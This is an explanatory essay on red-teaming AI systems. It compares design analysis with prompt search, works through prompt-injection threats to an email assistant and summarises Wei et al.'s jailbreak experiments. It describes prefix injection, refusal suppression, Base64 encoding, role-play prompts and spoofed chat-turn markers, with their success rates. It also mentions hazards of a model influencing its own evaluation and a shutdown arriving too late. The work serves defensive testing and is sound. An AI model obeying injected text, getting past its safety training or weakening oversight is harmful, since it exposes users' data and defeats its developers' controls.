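# Finding Failures in AI Systems: Design Analysis and Prompt Search

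## What counts as a failure, and two ways of looking for one

Red-teaming an AI system means trying to make it fail in order to learn how it can fail. Both the companies that make AI systems and outside researchers do this. Red teams get their ideas for what to try in two ways. In prompt search, testers try many inputs, by hand or by machine, and use the results to find inputs that cause failures. In design analysis, short for architecture-based analysis, testers work out what must be true for a system's safeguards to work as intended, ask what would happen if it were false, and then test the answer. Anything that must be true for the safeguards to work is a design assumption, whether or not anyone wrote it down.

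### Models, systems and an email assistant

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a model together with its instructions, filters, tools, data sources, permissions and users. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that definitions were ambiguous about where a model ends and a system begins. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, and that a system adds further components, including an interface. The EU AI Act draws a similar line, under which a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds components such as a user interface. When looking for failures, it helps to count permissions and users as part of the system too, because the harm a bad output can do depends on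 them.

Take an assistant that reads a user's email, summarises it on request and can send replies. Besides the model, it includes the developer's written instructions, a component that fetches the relevant messages, perhaps a filter that screens them, a tool that sends mail, and the user's account and its permissions.

Some failures of such a system have nothing to do with the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI video service that Microsoft's red team examined. The service used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, so an attacker could have uploaded a crafted file to reach the service's internal resources. Testers who only typed prompts into the model would have missed this. The distinction between system and model has also mattered in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers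 of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components around the model had elicited the behaviour.

### Failures and weaknesses

A failure is one observed case of a system doing what it should not do, such as the email assistant sending a stranger a figure from a confidential budget message. A weakness is the underlying property that made the failure possible, and it usually makes other failures possible too. One definition of *weakness* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, is "defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behavior". MITRE's *About CWE*, the introduction to a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, similarly describes a condition that could contribute to vulnerabilities under certain circumstances. By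 either definition, a weakness can exist before anything has gone wrong.

Testers can find a failure without finding the weakness that caused it. Microsoft's red team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused to produce illegal content when testers asked in text, but often complied when they laid the instructions over an image. Each of those responses was a failure, and the team recorded the weakness behind them as insufficient safety training. Often testers cannot identify the weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt draws out harmful content, testers may not know how likely it is to do so again, why it worked, or which other prompts would work.

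Calling something a failure also requires a standard of what the system should do, and for many harms nobody has agreed on one. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2024) reported that the organisers of a red-teaming contest at the hacker conference DEF CON used the model card, the document in which a developer describes how a model and its guardrails should behave. Any behaviour that significantly violated it counted as a flaw. Because a language model's outputs vary at random, contestants also had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Even so, a team of judges spent the whole weekend assessing reports by hand. For the email assistant, it is easy to judge whether it sent a message the user did not ask for, but much harder to judge whether it wrote a misleading summary.

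### Threat models, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A threat model describes who might cause harm, what access and resources they have, and what they want to achieve. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* gives one for a system much like the email assistant: a company assistant that can read, write and send email and has access to private company data. The attackers know something about the system and want the data. They hide instructions where the assistant will read them, and the company's finances or plans may become public.

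The threat model determines which tests are in scope and what counts as harm, so a result under one threat model may be weak evidence about another. CSET points out that a tool for tricking an assistant into leaking secrets by email does not fully represent the risk of the same assistant destroying digital infrastructure with no attacker involved. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' threat models, the person can likewise be either a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

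Jailbreaks and prompt injections belong to different threat models. A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. If the owner of the email assistant coaxes it into composing a scam letter, the owner is the adversary. In a prompt injection the owner is normally the victim. Someone else plants text in material the model reads, and the model then follows that text as if it were an instruction. (Many authors call this "indirect" prompt injection, and use the bare term for a wider class that includes text the user types.)

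A language model receives a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Prompt injection is possible because the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the emails all go into that one sequence. NIST (2025) traces many of the security vulnerabilities in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

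In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field, and badly written software runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely by using queries that keep commands and data separate. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix because they don't separate data from instructions internally. If so, training models and marking text as data can make an injection less likely to work, but may never rule it out. A filter for known attack phrases is even less effective, since an attacker can keep rewording the same request.

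*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injected instruction in the input from a successful attack. The attack succeeds only if the model follows that instruction instead of the user's task. If a user asks for a summary of an email that contains an injected instruction to send a message, an assistant that summarises the email correctly and sends nothing has not failed.

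Attackers already use the technique. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described phishing emails that carried a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) explains that the instructions were included so that, if the recipient overlooked the message, the assistant's summary might present it as legitimate or urgent. An assistant can therefore be useful to an attacker even if it cannot send mail. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. *EchoLeak* (2025) reconstructs a more serious case, in which a single crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a workplace assistant, leak data from a user's session without the user clicking on anything. No one is known to have exploited the flaw before the security group Aim Labs found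 it, and Microsoft patched it before the details became public.

### One test idea from each method

A design analyst starts with the plan of the email assistant. Strangers can put text into the model's input by writing to the user, and the sending tool acts with the user's authority. The system is therefore safe only if the model always treats the body of an email as material to summarise and never as a command. This is a design assumption, and nothing in how a language model takes its input guarantees it. To test it, the analyst plants a harmless request in a message from an outside address, asks the assistant for a summary, and checks whether it sends anything.

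By the same reasoning, attachments and calendar invitations are also worth testing, because they would bring outsiders' text into the same sequence. This reasoning also suggests a fix. David C relays a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email would then have no more power to send mail from the account than the stranger has, and the sending tool's safety would no longer depend on the model's judgement.

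Prompt search starts with a goal and makes many attempts to reach it. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest in which people wrote emails intended to make a simulated email assistant send a particular message to a particular address. Contestants could not see the model's replies, but after each submission the organisers told them which objectives it had met. Failed attempts carried no penalty. Over two rounds, 839 people made 461,640 attempts using 208,095 distinct prompts. About 29,000 of those prompts triggered the email-sending tool, and about 3,000 of these also got past the defences.

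Some of the successful emails contained no obvious attack wording and read like chatty notes from a colleague asking for a favour. An analyst could have predicted that some email would work, but the contestants had to find out by trying which ones would get past a given filter.

### How red-teaming came to mean prompting

Testing a plan by attacking its assumptions is much older than AI. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Defense set up formal red-team units, and a school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to question assumptions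 and argue against the prevailing view. Israel had done something similar after the 1973 war, because its analysts had unanimously dismissed Arab troop movements as no threat before it began.

The idea reached computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems. Later teams attacked whole organisations rather than software alone, so they also tried the locks on buildings and sent deceptive messages to staff.

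In AI, the term "red-teaming" took on a narrower meaning. At DEF CON in 2023, thousands of people tested eight language models, almost entirely by writing prompts to make them misbehave. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, written after that event, notes that prompting is an easy way to explore a model without access to its inner workings. It also cites experts who consider this closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the security sense. Some companies went beyond prompting. Google's published account of its own practice included attempts to steal a model and to plant hidden triggers in one, and NVIDIA's covered the whole development pipeline and included tabletop exercises. But when CSET returned to the conference a year later, most people there used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for adversarial testing by prompt.

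Majumdar and colleagues want to restore the older meaning of red-teaming. They distinguish micro-level red-teaming, which examines the model, from macro-level red-teaming, which examines the system through seven stages from inception to retirement. A macro-level team might ask at the inception stage whether the problem needs AI at all, and at the design stage it would ask how someone could corrupt or intercept the flow of data. They object that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, when it is too late to challenge the plan.

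It is hard to say how far practice has narrowed, because neither Majumdar and colleagues nor CSET counted what red teams do. Majumdar and colleagues argue from the literature, and CSET from talks and conversations at one conference. Microsoft's team, which had run more than 80 operations by October 2024, often attacked whole systems. Design analysis and prompt search can each be used on a model or a whole system. The contestants in the email challenge searched for prompts against a complete system, including its filters and tools, while someone who reasons from a model's training to a likely failure is doing design analysis of the model.

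### Where the test idea comes from

The two methods differ in where the test idea comes from. In design analysis, it comes from a claim about how the system works and a reason why that could lead to a failure. Computer-security testers have long used a version of this called the flaw hypothesis method. In prompt search, the idea comes from earlier results, or from generating many candidates and keeping those that work. In "architecture-based analysis", "architecture" covers the design of the whole system and how its developers trained the model, not just the layout of a network's layers. Four cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

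**An attack that uses the model's weights but has no theory of the weakness** is prompt search, even though it requires more access than most attackers have. The weights are the numbers inside the network that are set by training. With full access to them, an attacker can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a chosen output, and apply such changes repeatedly. The attacker ends up with an input that works but no explanation of why. If the attacker then studied that input, formed a hypothesis about the weakness and used it to predict a different failure, testing that prediction would be design analysis.

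Suppose an outsider infers that instructions and data share one channel in the email assistant. They have no weights, code or internal documents, only some general knowledge of language models and perhaps the observation that the assistant once obeyed a formatting request inside a forwarded message. Concluding that a calendar invitation could also carry a command is design analysis, even if the inference turns out to be wrong. Because it could be wrong, it has to be tested.

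In an **adaptive attack**, the attacker adjusts the attack to the particular defence it faces, combining design analysis with prompt search. The organisers of the email contest told contestants how the defences worked but withheld some details, such as the exact markers one defence placed around email text. The top-ranked teams frequently imitated a different kind of marker in their emails, the kind that separates the user's turn from the assistant's, so that the model would mistake the email's text for a new request from the user. This required knowing how chat models arrange their input, but finding a version that got past a given filter still took repeated submissions. For the second round, Abdelnabi and colleagues stripped such markers from the input and blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks, so the attackers had to adapt again.

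**Running a fixed benchmark.** A benchmark is a set list of test inputs with a rule for scoring the results. Someone originally found those inputs by analysis or search, but running the benchmark involves neither, because the tester derives nothing from the system at hand and no result changes what is tested next. Benchmarks are useful for comparing models on equal terms, but Bullwinkel and colleagues keep them separate from red-teaming because they measure kinds of harm that people have already defined. Results also depend heavily on which benchmark the tester picks. On earlier benchmarks, fewer than 5% of attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, but 32% succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest against it. The replay was also a fixed list, so the higher figure reflects the searching that contestants had already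 done against other models.

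## Deriving possible failures from a system's design

In the 1970s, security testers developed a procedure, called the flaw hypothesis methodology, for analyzing the design of operating systems that many people shared. Clark Weissman (1995) gives a full account in the *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, a guide for the US Naval Research Laboratory. Weissman describes the method as his own, but Irvine and Levin, in *Teaching Security Engineering Principles*, credit his colleague R. R. Linde.

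Weissman starts from an argument about what would make a system secure. Suppose the system's starting state s₀ is secure, the system can change state only through a fixed set of operations, and each operation f turns any secure state s into a secure state f(s). Then, by induction, every state the system can reach is secure. Testers look for a way to make one of these premises false. If the system starts with a wrong entry in its list of permissions, s₀ is not secure. If someone inserts their own code, the set of operations is no longer fixed. If an operation lets information leak from one user to another, it does not preserve security.

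The testers work mostly from documents. A security policy defines who may do what, a specification describes how the system will enforce the policy, the code implements the specification, and a manual explains to operators how to run the code. A flaw is a place where one of these doesn't follow from the one before it.

### The four stages

In the first stage, the team looks for possible flaws. Members study the documents, then meet for a long session in which someone who knows the system explains each part and the others look for weaknesses in it. The team writes a one-page sheet for each suspected flaw, describing the flaw, where it is in the design and a way to attack it. They also rate each flaw high, medium or low for how likely it is to exist, how much damage it would do, and how much work it would take to demonstrate.

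Next the team confirms or rejects the suspected flaws, starting with the likely and damaging ones. Testers do most of this at a desk, reading the code and specifications and reasoning through what would happen. Weissman likens this to the thought experiments of early physics. Live tests take a lot of work to prepare and can wreck the system, so the team keeps them mainly for complicated flaws and flaws that depend on timing, and runs them on a separate copy. The aim is only to show that a flaw exists. Weissman advises against asking testers to break in and retrieve a dummy file, because preparing and debugging the break-in takes time they could spend finding more flaws.

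The third stage is generalisation, in which the team asks why a confirmed flaw exists and where else the same cause might have produced flaws. This gives the team new suspected flaws to check. In one IBM operating system, testers traced a simple coding error to a macro, a piece of code that programmers reuse, which led them to the same flaw in several places. The team also looks for ways to combine minor flaws into a serious one, which Weissman calls "beading".

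The last stage is elimination, in which the developer repairs the flaw or the owner limits the risk in another way, for instance by restricting who can use the system. Flaws in the design are generally harder to repair than flaws in the code. After a repair, the team has to test again because the repair may have introduced new flaws. A security course at UC Davis still teaches these stages, though testers usually leave out elimination, according to the course slides (2025).

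### Ten places to look

Weissman lists the ten sources that had produced the most suspected flaws:

1. past flaws in similar systems
2. unclear design
3. ways around a control that everything else relies on
4. incomplete interfaces, and memory or data that two parts share without anyone having planned it
5. departures from the security policy
6. false initial conditions and assumptions
7. oddities of the particular system
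8. the habits of the people who operate it
9. the tools and practices of its developers
10. implementation errors

He writes, "If the secure design cannot be clearly described, it probably has holes." The team asks where the system stores its permissions, who can change them, and which parts of the protection depend on hardware, software or people. It looks harder wherever an answer is vague.

Interfaces go wrong partly because managers divide work by component and seldom make anyone responsible for what happens between components. Weissman's examples include TENEX, an operating system that compared a typed password with the stored one letter by letter, stopping at the first mismatch. Users could choose where in memory their guess was stored. A user could place its first letter at the very end of one page of memory, with the next page unavailable. The comparison would continue into the missing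 page, causing a different error, only if that letter was right. The user could then find the remaining letters in the same way. For an eight-letter password in a 26-letter alphabet, this cuts the maximum number of guesses from 26⁸, about 209 billion, to 8 × 26, which is 208. The flaw arose because the password checker worked on memory that the user controlled.

Designers often bury their initial assumptions in long documents or never write them down. Weissman's sample sheet concerns a system that may have arrived from its vendor with a security officer's training account still active. The tester tried a few obvious passwords, including "ADMIN", and gained full control. The design may have been sound on the assumption that only real security officers had such accounts, but that assumption was false for this system from the start.

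Implementation errors come last because, Weissman writes, "there is no logic to them". Many are typing mistakes, which an analyst cannot deduce from a design. He makes exceptions for errors that follow a pattern, such as forgetting one of the cases in a conditional statement. For the rest, trying many inputs may well be the better method.

### How many flaws the method found

Weissman quotes a 1976 study in which Galie and Linde tested OS/VS2 Release 3, an IBM operating system that people had expected to be hard to break. They found more than twenty "exposures" in under ten person-hours. They went on to confirm about one flaw per tester per hour, and wrote that only lack of time limited the total.

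He estimates a much slower rate for a typical project. Four people working for six months would write up about 1,000 suspected flaws, check the 400 most important and confirm 50 to 100 of them. That is one confirmed flaw for every one to two weeks of a person's work, which is 40 to 80 times slower than the IBM rate, assuming a 40-hour week.

Neither figure shows that the method beats any other, because Weissman reports no comparison with a team that spent the same hours on the same system but used a different method. The IBM testers were also unusually expert, since Linde had helped to develop the method. And the system may have been full of flaws. Weissman treats a high rate as a sign of a weak system, and expects far fewer flaws in systems designed for high security. The counts also leave out severity, although his categories range from harmless flaws to flaws that give an attacker total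 control.

The figures also don't measure how many flaws remained, though if testers are still finding one an hour when they stop, there are probably more. Weissman says that penetration testing cannot show that a system has no flaws, and that it is only as thorough as the people doing it. According to the UC Davis slides, the value of a study lies in its documentation and conclusions, such as whether flaws are endemic, rather than in whether the testers got in.

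### Starting from the attacker

Testers can also start from the likely attackers, an approach called threat modelling. They write a threat model for each attacker, including the techniques that attacker tends to use. They then work out which parts of the system these attackers could reach, rank the possible attacks by likelihood and damage, and imitate the highest-ranked ones. For an email assistant, one likely attacker is a fraudster who wants to redirect a payment and can only send mail. Testers would therefore give a false invoice much higher priority than an attempt to steal the model's weights.

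Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red teams should borrow this practice from cybersecurity. They draw on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cybersecurity red-teaming. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the test or a stage for scanning the system and analysing its vulnerabilities, and no cybersecurity paper reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published research, and teams that test commercial products may do more. Sinha and colleagues also relay the criticism that some jailbreak research pursues small gains in attack success without asking whether the attacker could find the same content with a web search.

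Other researchers think AI differs so much from ordinary software that cybersecurity's procedures would impose the wrong structure on a quickly changing field. Sinha and colleagues answer that attackers take the easiest route, whether through a model or through old software. This is persuasive for an email assistant, where the easiest route may be a badly written program for opening attachments, but less so for harms such as damage to a user's mental health. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that cybersecurity teams have mostly dealt with harm to organisations, and recommend bringing in psychologists and other specialists for tests of this kind.

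### Starting from the loss

Threat modelling helps less when nobody is attacking. Engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries use a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find accidents that can arise from how parts of a system interact. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that a system can end in a loss even when every component operates properly.

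*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes four steps. The analyst first names the losses that matter to the people involved and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. For the email assistant, a loss might be the user's privacy, and a hazard might be a draft that contains private details and is addressed to someone who should not see them.

In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what information comes back. Here, the user instructs the assistant, the assistant operates the mail account, and the user sees some record of the result. In the third step, the analyst takes each instruction in the diagram and asks whether it could be unsafe to give it, to not give it, to give it too early or too late, or to let it last too long or stop too soon. In the fourth step, the analyst works out why each of these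 might happen. For example, a user might stop the assistant too late because the record of sent mail updates only once an hour.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a calendar assistant that can list events, change them and send email. In its example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting with a colleague. There is no attacker and every tool works as intended, but the assistant moves the meeting and emails the colleague an explanation that reveals the appointment.

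Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from this hazard and others. Notifications must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the assistant must promptly tell everyone attending about a change. They turn these into rules for separate software to enforce each time the assistant tries to use a tool. The software can block an action, require one, allow one, or ask the user to confirm it. Without the rules, an automated checker quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data in a formal model of the system. With the rules, it found none among the sequences it covered, and the assistant could still reschedule events and notify people. The guarantee depends on private information being labelled correctly, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software for a real system.

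In a larger application, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines an AI agent that writes code inside the company that developed it. The paper reconstructs a generic version of such a company from public documents and identifies eight hazards. These include safeguards that do not match what the model can do, and a model that influences the criteria by which people evaluate it. Carlucci and colleagues give particular attention to a shutdown command that comes after the agent has already done harm. Even if the command works, it could come too late because the company's decision procedure is slow or because the warning sits in a queue before it reaches anyone. They had no operational data to confirm that these hazards occur at any real company, so the hazards remain possibilities to check.

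### The email assistant, worked through

Suppose the developer of the email assistant has written down its design. One component fetches new mail and passes it to a filter, which blocks suspicious messages. The model receives the remaining messages and the user's request, and can draft replies. The user approves each draft before a tool sends it. The developer tests new versions on a separate copy. An analyst can draw at least six assumptions from this description.

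*The model treats incoming mail as material to summarise.* If it instead acts on requests in the mail, a stranger's email can cause the assistant to send something. Planting a harmless request will test for this. Doshi and colleagues consider a strict rule for their calendar assistant that blocks email once the assistant has read the user's events. A similar rule here would disable the sending tool after the model has read a message from outside. The assistant could then no longer answer the mail it had just read, which is a large part of its purpose. The developer would probably let it reply with the user's approval, and safety would then depend on the approval screen.

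*The filter reads the same content as the model.* Many emails contain a plain and a formatted version of their text, and the two can differ. If the filter checks the plain version but the model receives the formatted one, an instruction in the formatted version can reach the model unchecked. The same could happen with an attachment that the system converts to text after filtering. To test this, the analyst puts a different harmless marker in each part of a message, then compares logs of what the filter and the model received. The design change is to convert each message to text once, before filtering, and give that text to both.

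*The assistant's permissions match its task.* Summarising mail requires only permission to read some of it. The developer may have given the assistant a credential that also allows it to delete messages, forward the archive or change the account's settings, because a single credential was simpler to set up. A mistaken or manipulated model could then do any of these things. To find excess permissions without involving the model, the analyst can use the assistant's credential in a test account to attempt every operation the task does not need, and record which succeed. The remedy is what Irvine and Levin call least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the privilege its job requires. Summarising would get a read-only credential, and the sending tool would accept only recipients already in the conversation.

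*The user sees what they are approving.* The approval screen might show a short description written by the model, such as "Reply to Anna confirming Tuesday", while the actual message has a second recipient and an attachment. The draft might also change after the user approves it. Weissman describes flaws of this second kind in 1970s operating systems, where an attacker could alter a value after a program checked it and before the program used it. The analyst prepares a draft with an extra recipient and a long body, compares the approval screen with the message that arrives, and then tries to alter a draft between approval and sending. The design could be changed so that ordinary code displays the complete message and every recipient, and the sending tool rejects anything that differs from the approved copy. People also stop reading screens that appear too often, and Doshi and colleagues would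 ask for confirmation only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

*The user can stop the assistant in time.* This assumption comes from the STPA question about instructions that arrive too late. Suppose the user approves a batch of replies, notices a mistake and presses stop. If the button halts only the model, messages already in the mail server's queue will still go out. The analyst queues twenty messages to test addresses, presses stop after the first and counts how many arrive. Holding outgoing mail for a minute and connecting the stop button to the queue would give the user a chance to intervene.

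The test environment may not be isolated. If a copy of the assistant still holds a working credential for a real account, a successful test attack sends real mail to real people. Before running any attack, the analyst should try to send a harmless message from the test environment to an outside address that the team owns. If it arrives, testing should wait. A safer design blocks outside connections by default and uses a dummy mail server that stores messages without delivering them. The copy still needs the same filters and permissions as the real system, or the test results will not apply to that system.

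The analyst can settle several of these from the design documents, which should show where the filter sits and what the credential permits. Only a live test will show how the model responds to a planted request. The filter and the approval screen can both fail because a person or program checks one version of a message and the system acts on another. The analyst can then look for other places where that could happen, such as an activity log that records the model's description of an action instead of the action itself.

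### A model without a specification

The main objection to applying this approach to AI is that a trained model has no design of the kind Weissman's testers read. They could compare code with a specification, but nobody writes a specification for what a model's weights do. Doshi and colleagues note that this makes errors from interacting parts harder to predict. Sinha and colleagues add that models routinely succeed and fail in ways people did not expect, and that it is often hard to tell why a model failed, even afterwards. Weissman recognised that his method depended on design documents. He wrote that policies other than secrecy, including safety, had as yet "no evidence chain to examine for flaws".

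The system around the model, however, does have a design. Five of the six assumptions above concern software, permissions, screens and procedures. An analyst can examine these by treating the model as a component that might produce any output and asking what the rest of the system would allow. Rismani and colleagues similarly drew the boundaries of their analyses around how people develop and use a model, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

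This reply works as long as the harm has to pass through something outside the model. A sending tool that accepts only approved recipients will stop a message to a stranger, regardless of why the model wrote it. The tool cannot stop a misleading summary, which reaches the same user by the same route as an accurate one. With a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, an analyst has even less to examine outside the model. Strict controls also make a system less useful, which Doshi and colleagues accept. They concentrate on assistants with one narrow task because precise safety requirements are hard to state for a general-purpose assistant.

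Considering the surrounding design does not resolve the second part of the objection, that analysts examine only the assumptions they notice. Irvine and Levin say the flaw hypothesis methodology is "not a formula for completeness", and Carlucci and colleagues expect that different analysts working from the same sources would find different hazards. STPA's fixed questions help somewhat. An analyst who has to ask whether each instruction could come too late will ask this about the stop button even if nobody on the team had thought of it, provided that someone put the button on the diagram. Judging whether a list of assumptions is complete is a separate problem.

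Assumptions can also become false after the analysis. Carlucci and colleagues describe a company that upgrades its model overnight while its monitoring remains calibrated to the old one. Rismani and colleagues found that retraining and new uses could outpace existing safeguards. An analyst therefore has to recheck the list whenever the model changes. To predict how the new model will behave, they also need evidence about the model itself, beginning with how its developers trained it.

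## Predicting a model's failures from its training

Companies publish few details of how they train their models, but the main steps are well known. In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. An analyst can look for assumptions in this sequence, much as Weissman's testers looked for them in a specification. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) did this in *Jailbroken*, arrived at two hypotheses about why safety training fails, and used them to design jailbreaks.

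### From the training to the failure

Training rewards a model for continuing text plausibly, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. These objectives rarely conflict in ordinary use. Wei and colleagues reasoned that an attacker could write a request that makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text in an improbable way. They call this "competing objectives".

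The conflict is built into the quantity that training maximises. For InstructGPT, whose training method OpenAI carried over to GPT-4, that quantity was roughly R − βD + γL. R is the score for responses that people prefer, D measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier version of itself, L measures how well it still predicts ordinary text, and β and γ are weights. Even while a developer trains the model to refuse, the last two terms favour its earlier behaviour.

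This suggests two kinds of attack. In prefix injection, the user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Instruction training makes the model likely to obey. Once the phrase is there, pretraining makes it likely to continue with the answer, because in ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening. In refusal suppression, the user forbids the apologies and stock words that refusals usually contain.

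The other hypothesis, mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model should be able to understand some inputs that no one has trained it to refuse. One example is Base64, which rewrites any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models learn it from the web, but safety examples probably contain very little of it. Rare languages and unusual output formats are other candidates. The hypothesis also predicts that the attack will fail on models that cannot read the disguised request.

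### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, which were among the most capable models of the time. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the two companies' own red-teaming. They also had GPT-4 write more requests, kept the 317 that both models refused, and did not look at these until they had collected the data. They labelled the replies by hand as refusals, harmful answers or unclear, but did not grade how accurate or useful the harmful answers were.

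The table gives the share of the 32 curated requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request, Base64 reply | 34% | 38% |
| Base64 request, ordinary reply | 9% | 0% |
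| AIM, a role-play prompt from a public forum | 75% | 0% |
| Combination of ideas from both hypotheses | 94% | 81% |

The combined attack did about as well on the 317 unseen requests, scoring 93% on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude. On the same requests, AIM scored 86% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude.

A high success rate doesn't show why an attack works, since a long, strange prompt might simply confuse the model. Ablations, which are weakened versions of the attacks, test this by keeping the prompt's layout and changing only the part that is supposed to matter. When Wei and colleagues replaced the agreeable opening with "Hello!", success on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed another attack's rules about wording, so that the prompt invited apologies instead of forbidding them, success fell from 25% to 0%. The reversed prompt was about as long and odd as the original, so length and oddness cannot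 explain the difference.

These numbers are small, though. The first difference, seven requests against two, could be luck, but eight against none is harder to dismiss. Prefix injection never worked on Claude, so its ablation tested nothing there.

The ablations support mismatched generalisation less clearly. Encoding only the request succeeded on 9% of requests, and success reached 34% only when the model had to encode its reply as well, so unfamiliar input does not seem to be the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues infer that what the model has already written in a reply affects whether it refuses, which is also how prefix injection works. Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, whose replies to the Base64 attack were unclear 91% of the time and harmful 3% of the time. The weakness appeared in the model that could read the encoding, as the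 hypothesis predicts, although the two models also differed in other ways.

### How much the theory contributed

Wei and colleagues conclude that attacks based on their hypotheses outperform existing improvised ones, but their experiment supports this only weakly. They compared about twenty of their own attacks with just four from the forum, the top two by votes and the top two by the site's own score on one day in April 2023. Their best attack therefore came from a much larger group.

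The average success rates show a different pattern from the best scores. Without the control, the ablations, the forum prompts and an attack that changed the system's own instructions, 19 attacks remain. On GPT-4, they succeeded on an average of 35% of the curated requests, compared with about 45% for the four forum prompts. On Claude, they averaged 24%, compared with 2% for the forum prompts. The forum prompts had the advantage that users had already picked them as the best of many, but they were also public, so companies could train against them. Anthropic seems to have done so, since Claude refused even a harmless question about unicorns when it was placed inside some of the role-play prompts.

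AIM combines role play with a prescribed opening for the model's answers. Whoever wrote it found a way to exploit competing objectives without needing the hypothesis.

The derived attacks also came partly from trial and error. Wei and colleagues tested them all on the 32 curated requests, then tested only the three most successful methods, including AIM, on the larger set. Because that set was kept unseen, the attacks could not have been fitted to its particular requests, but they could have been fitted to the two models, which were the same in both rounds. The "adaptive" result of 100% on both models doesn't support the theory either, because a request counted as a success if any of 28 attacks worked, including the forum ones.

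Both hypotheses still pointed to real classes of failure, and the ablations support the proposed reason for at least one of them. The hypotheses also led to attacks that worked on Claude when the popular public ones did not. The experiment cannot show that reasoning from training finds more failures for the same effort, because it has no record of the hours spent or the ideas discarded on either side. Wei and colleagues call their confirmation indirect, since they could not inspect how either company had trained its model.

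### Same meaning, different form

Outsiders seldom know which inputs a company's safety training covered, so they can't check directly whether an input falls outside it. In *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem*, Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues (2025) propose a test that doesn't require this knowledge. It uses pairs of inputs with the same meaning, such as a request in English and its Welsh translation, or a text sent in one message and the same text split over several. A system is safe under a transformation, such as translation, if a safe response to either input in a pair guarantees a safe response to the other. If the system refuses one and answers the other harmfully, the difference must come from the form of the request or from chance, since the content is the same.

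This covers much of mismatched generalisation but excludes competing objectives, because adding rules about how to answer changes what the user is asking for.

Broomfield and colleagues found that text attacks had similar average success rates in a single message (21.0%) and split over several (24.1%). These averages hide some differences in which attacks succeeded. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split, and 8.3% worked only in a single message. A tester who used only one layout would have missed some of these failures, especially if they used only single messages. Some of the mismatches are probably due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time, but chance alone would not produce such a large imbalance between the layouts.

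They also tried to repair the weakness. If an unfamiliar form causes the failure, restating the request in a familiar form should restore the refusal. They had GPT-4o rewrite each input as a plain English instruction, and blocked the original whenever the model refused the rewritten version. The success rate of two attacks that hid requests in images fell from 44% to 6%, while refusals of harmless inputs rose from 13% to 17%. This is good evidence for the hypothesis, though some of the improvement may come from giving the model a second chance to refuse.

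### Rare languages

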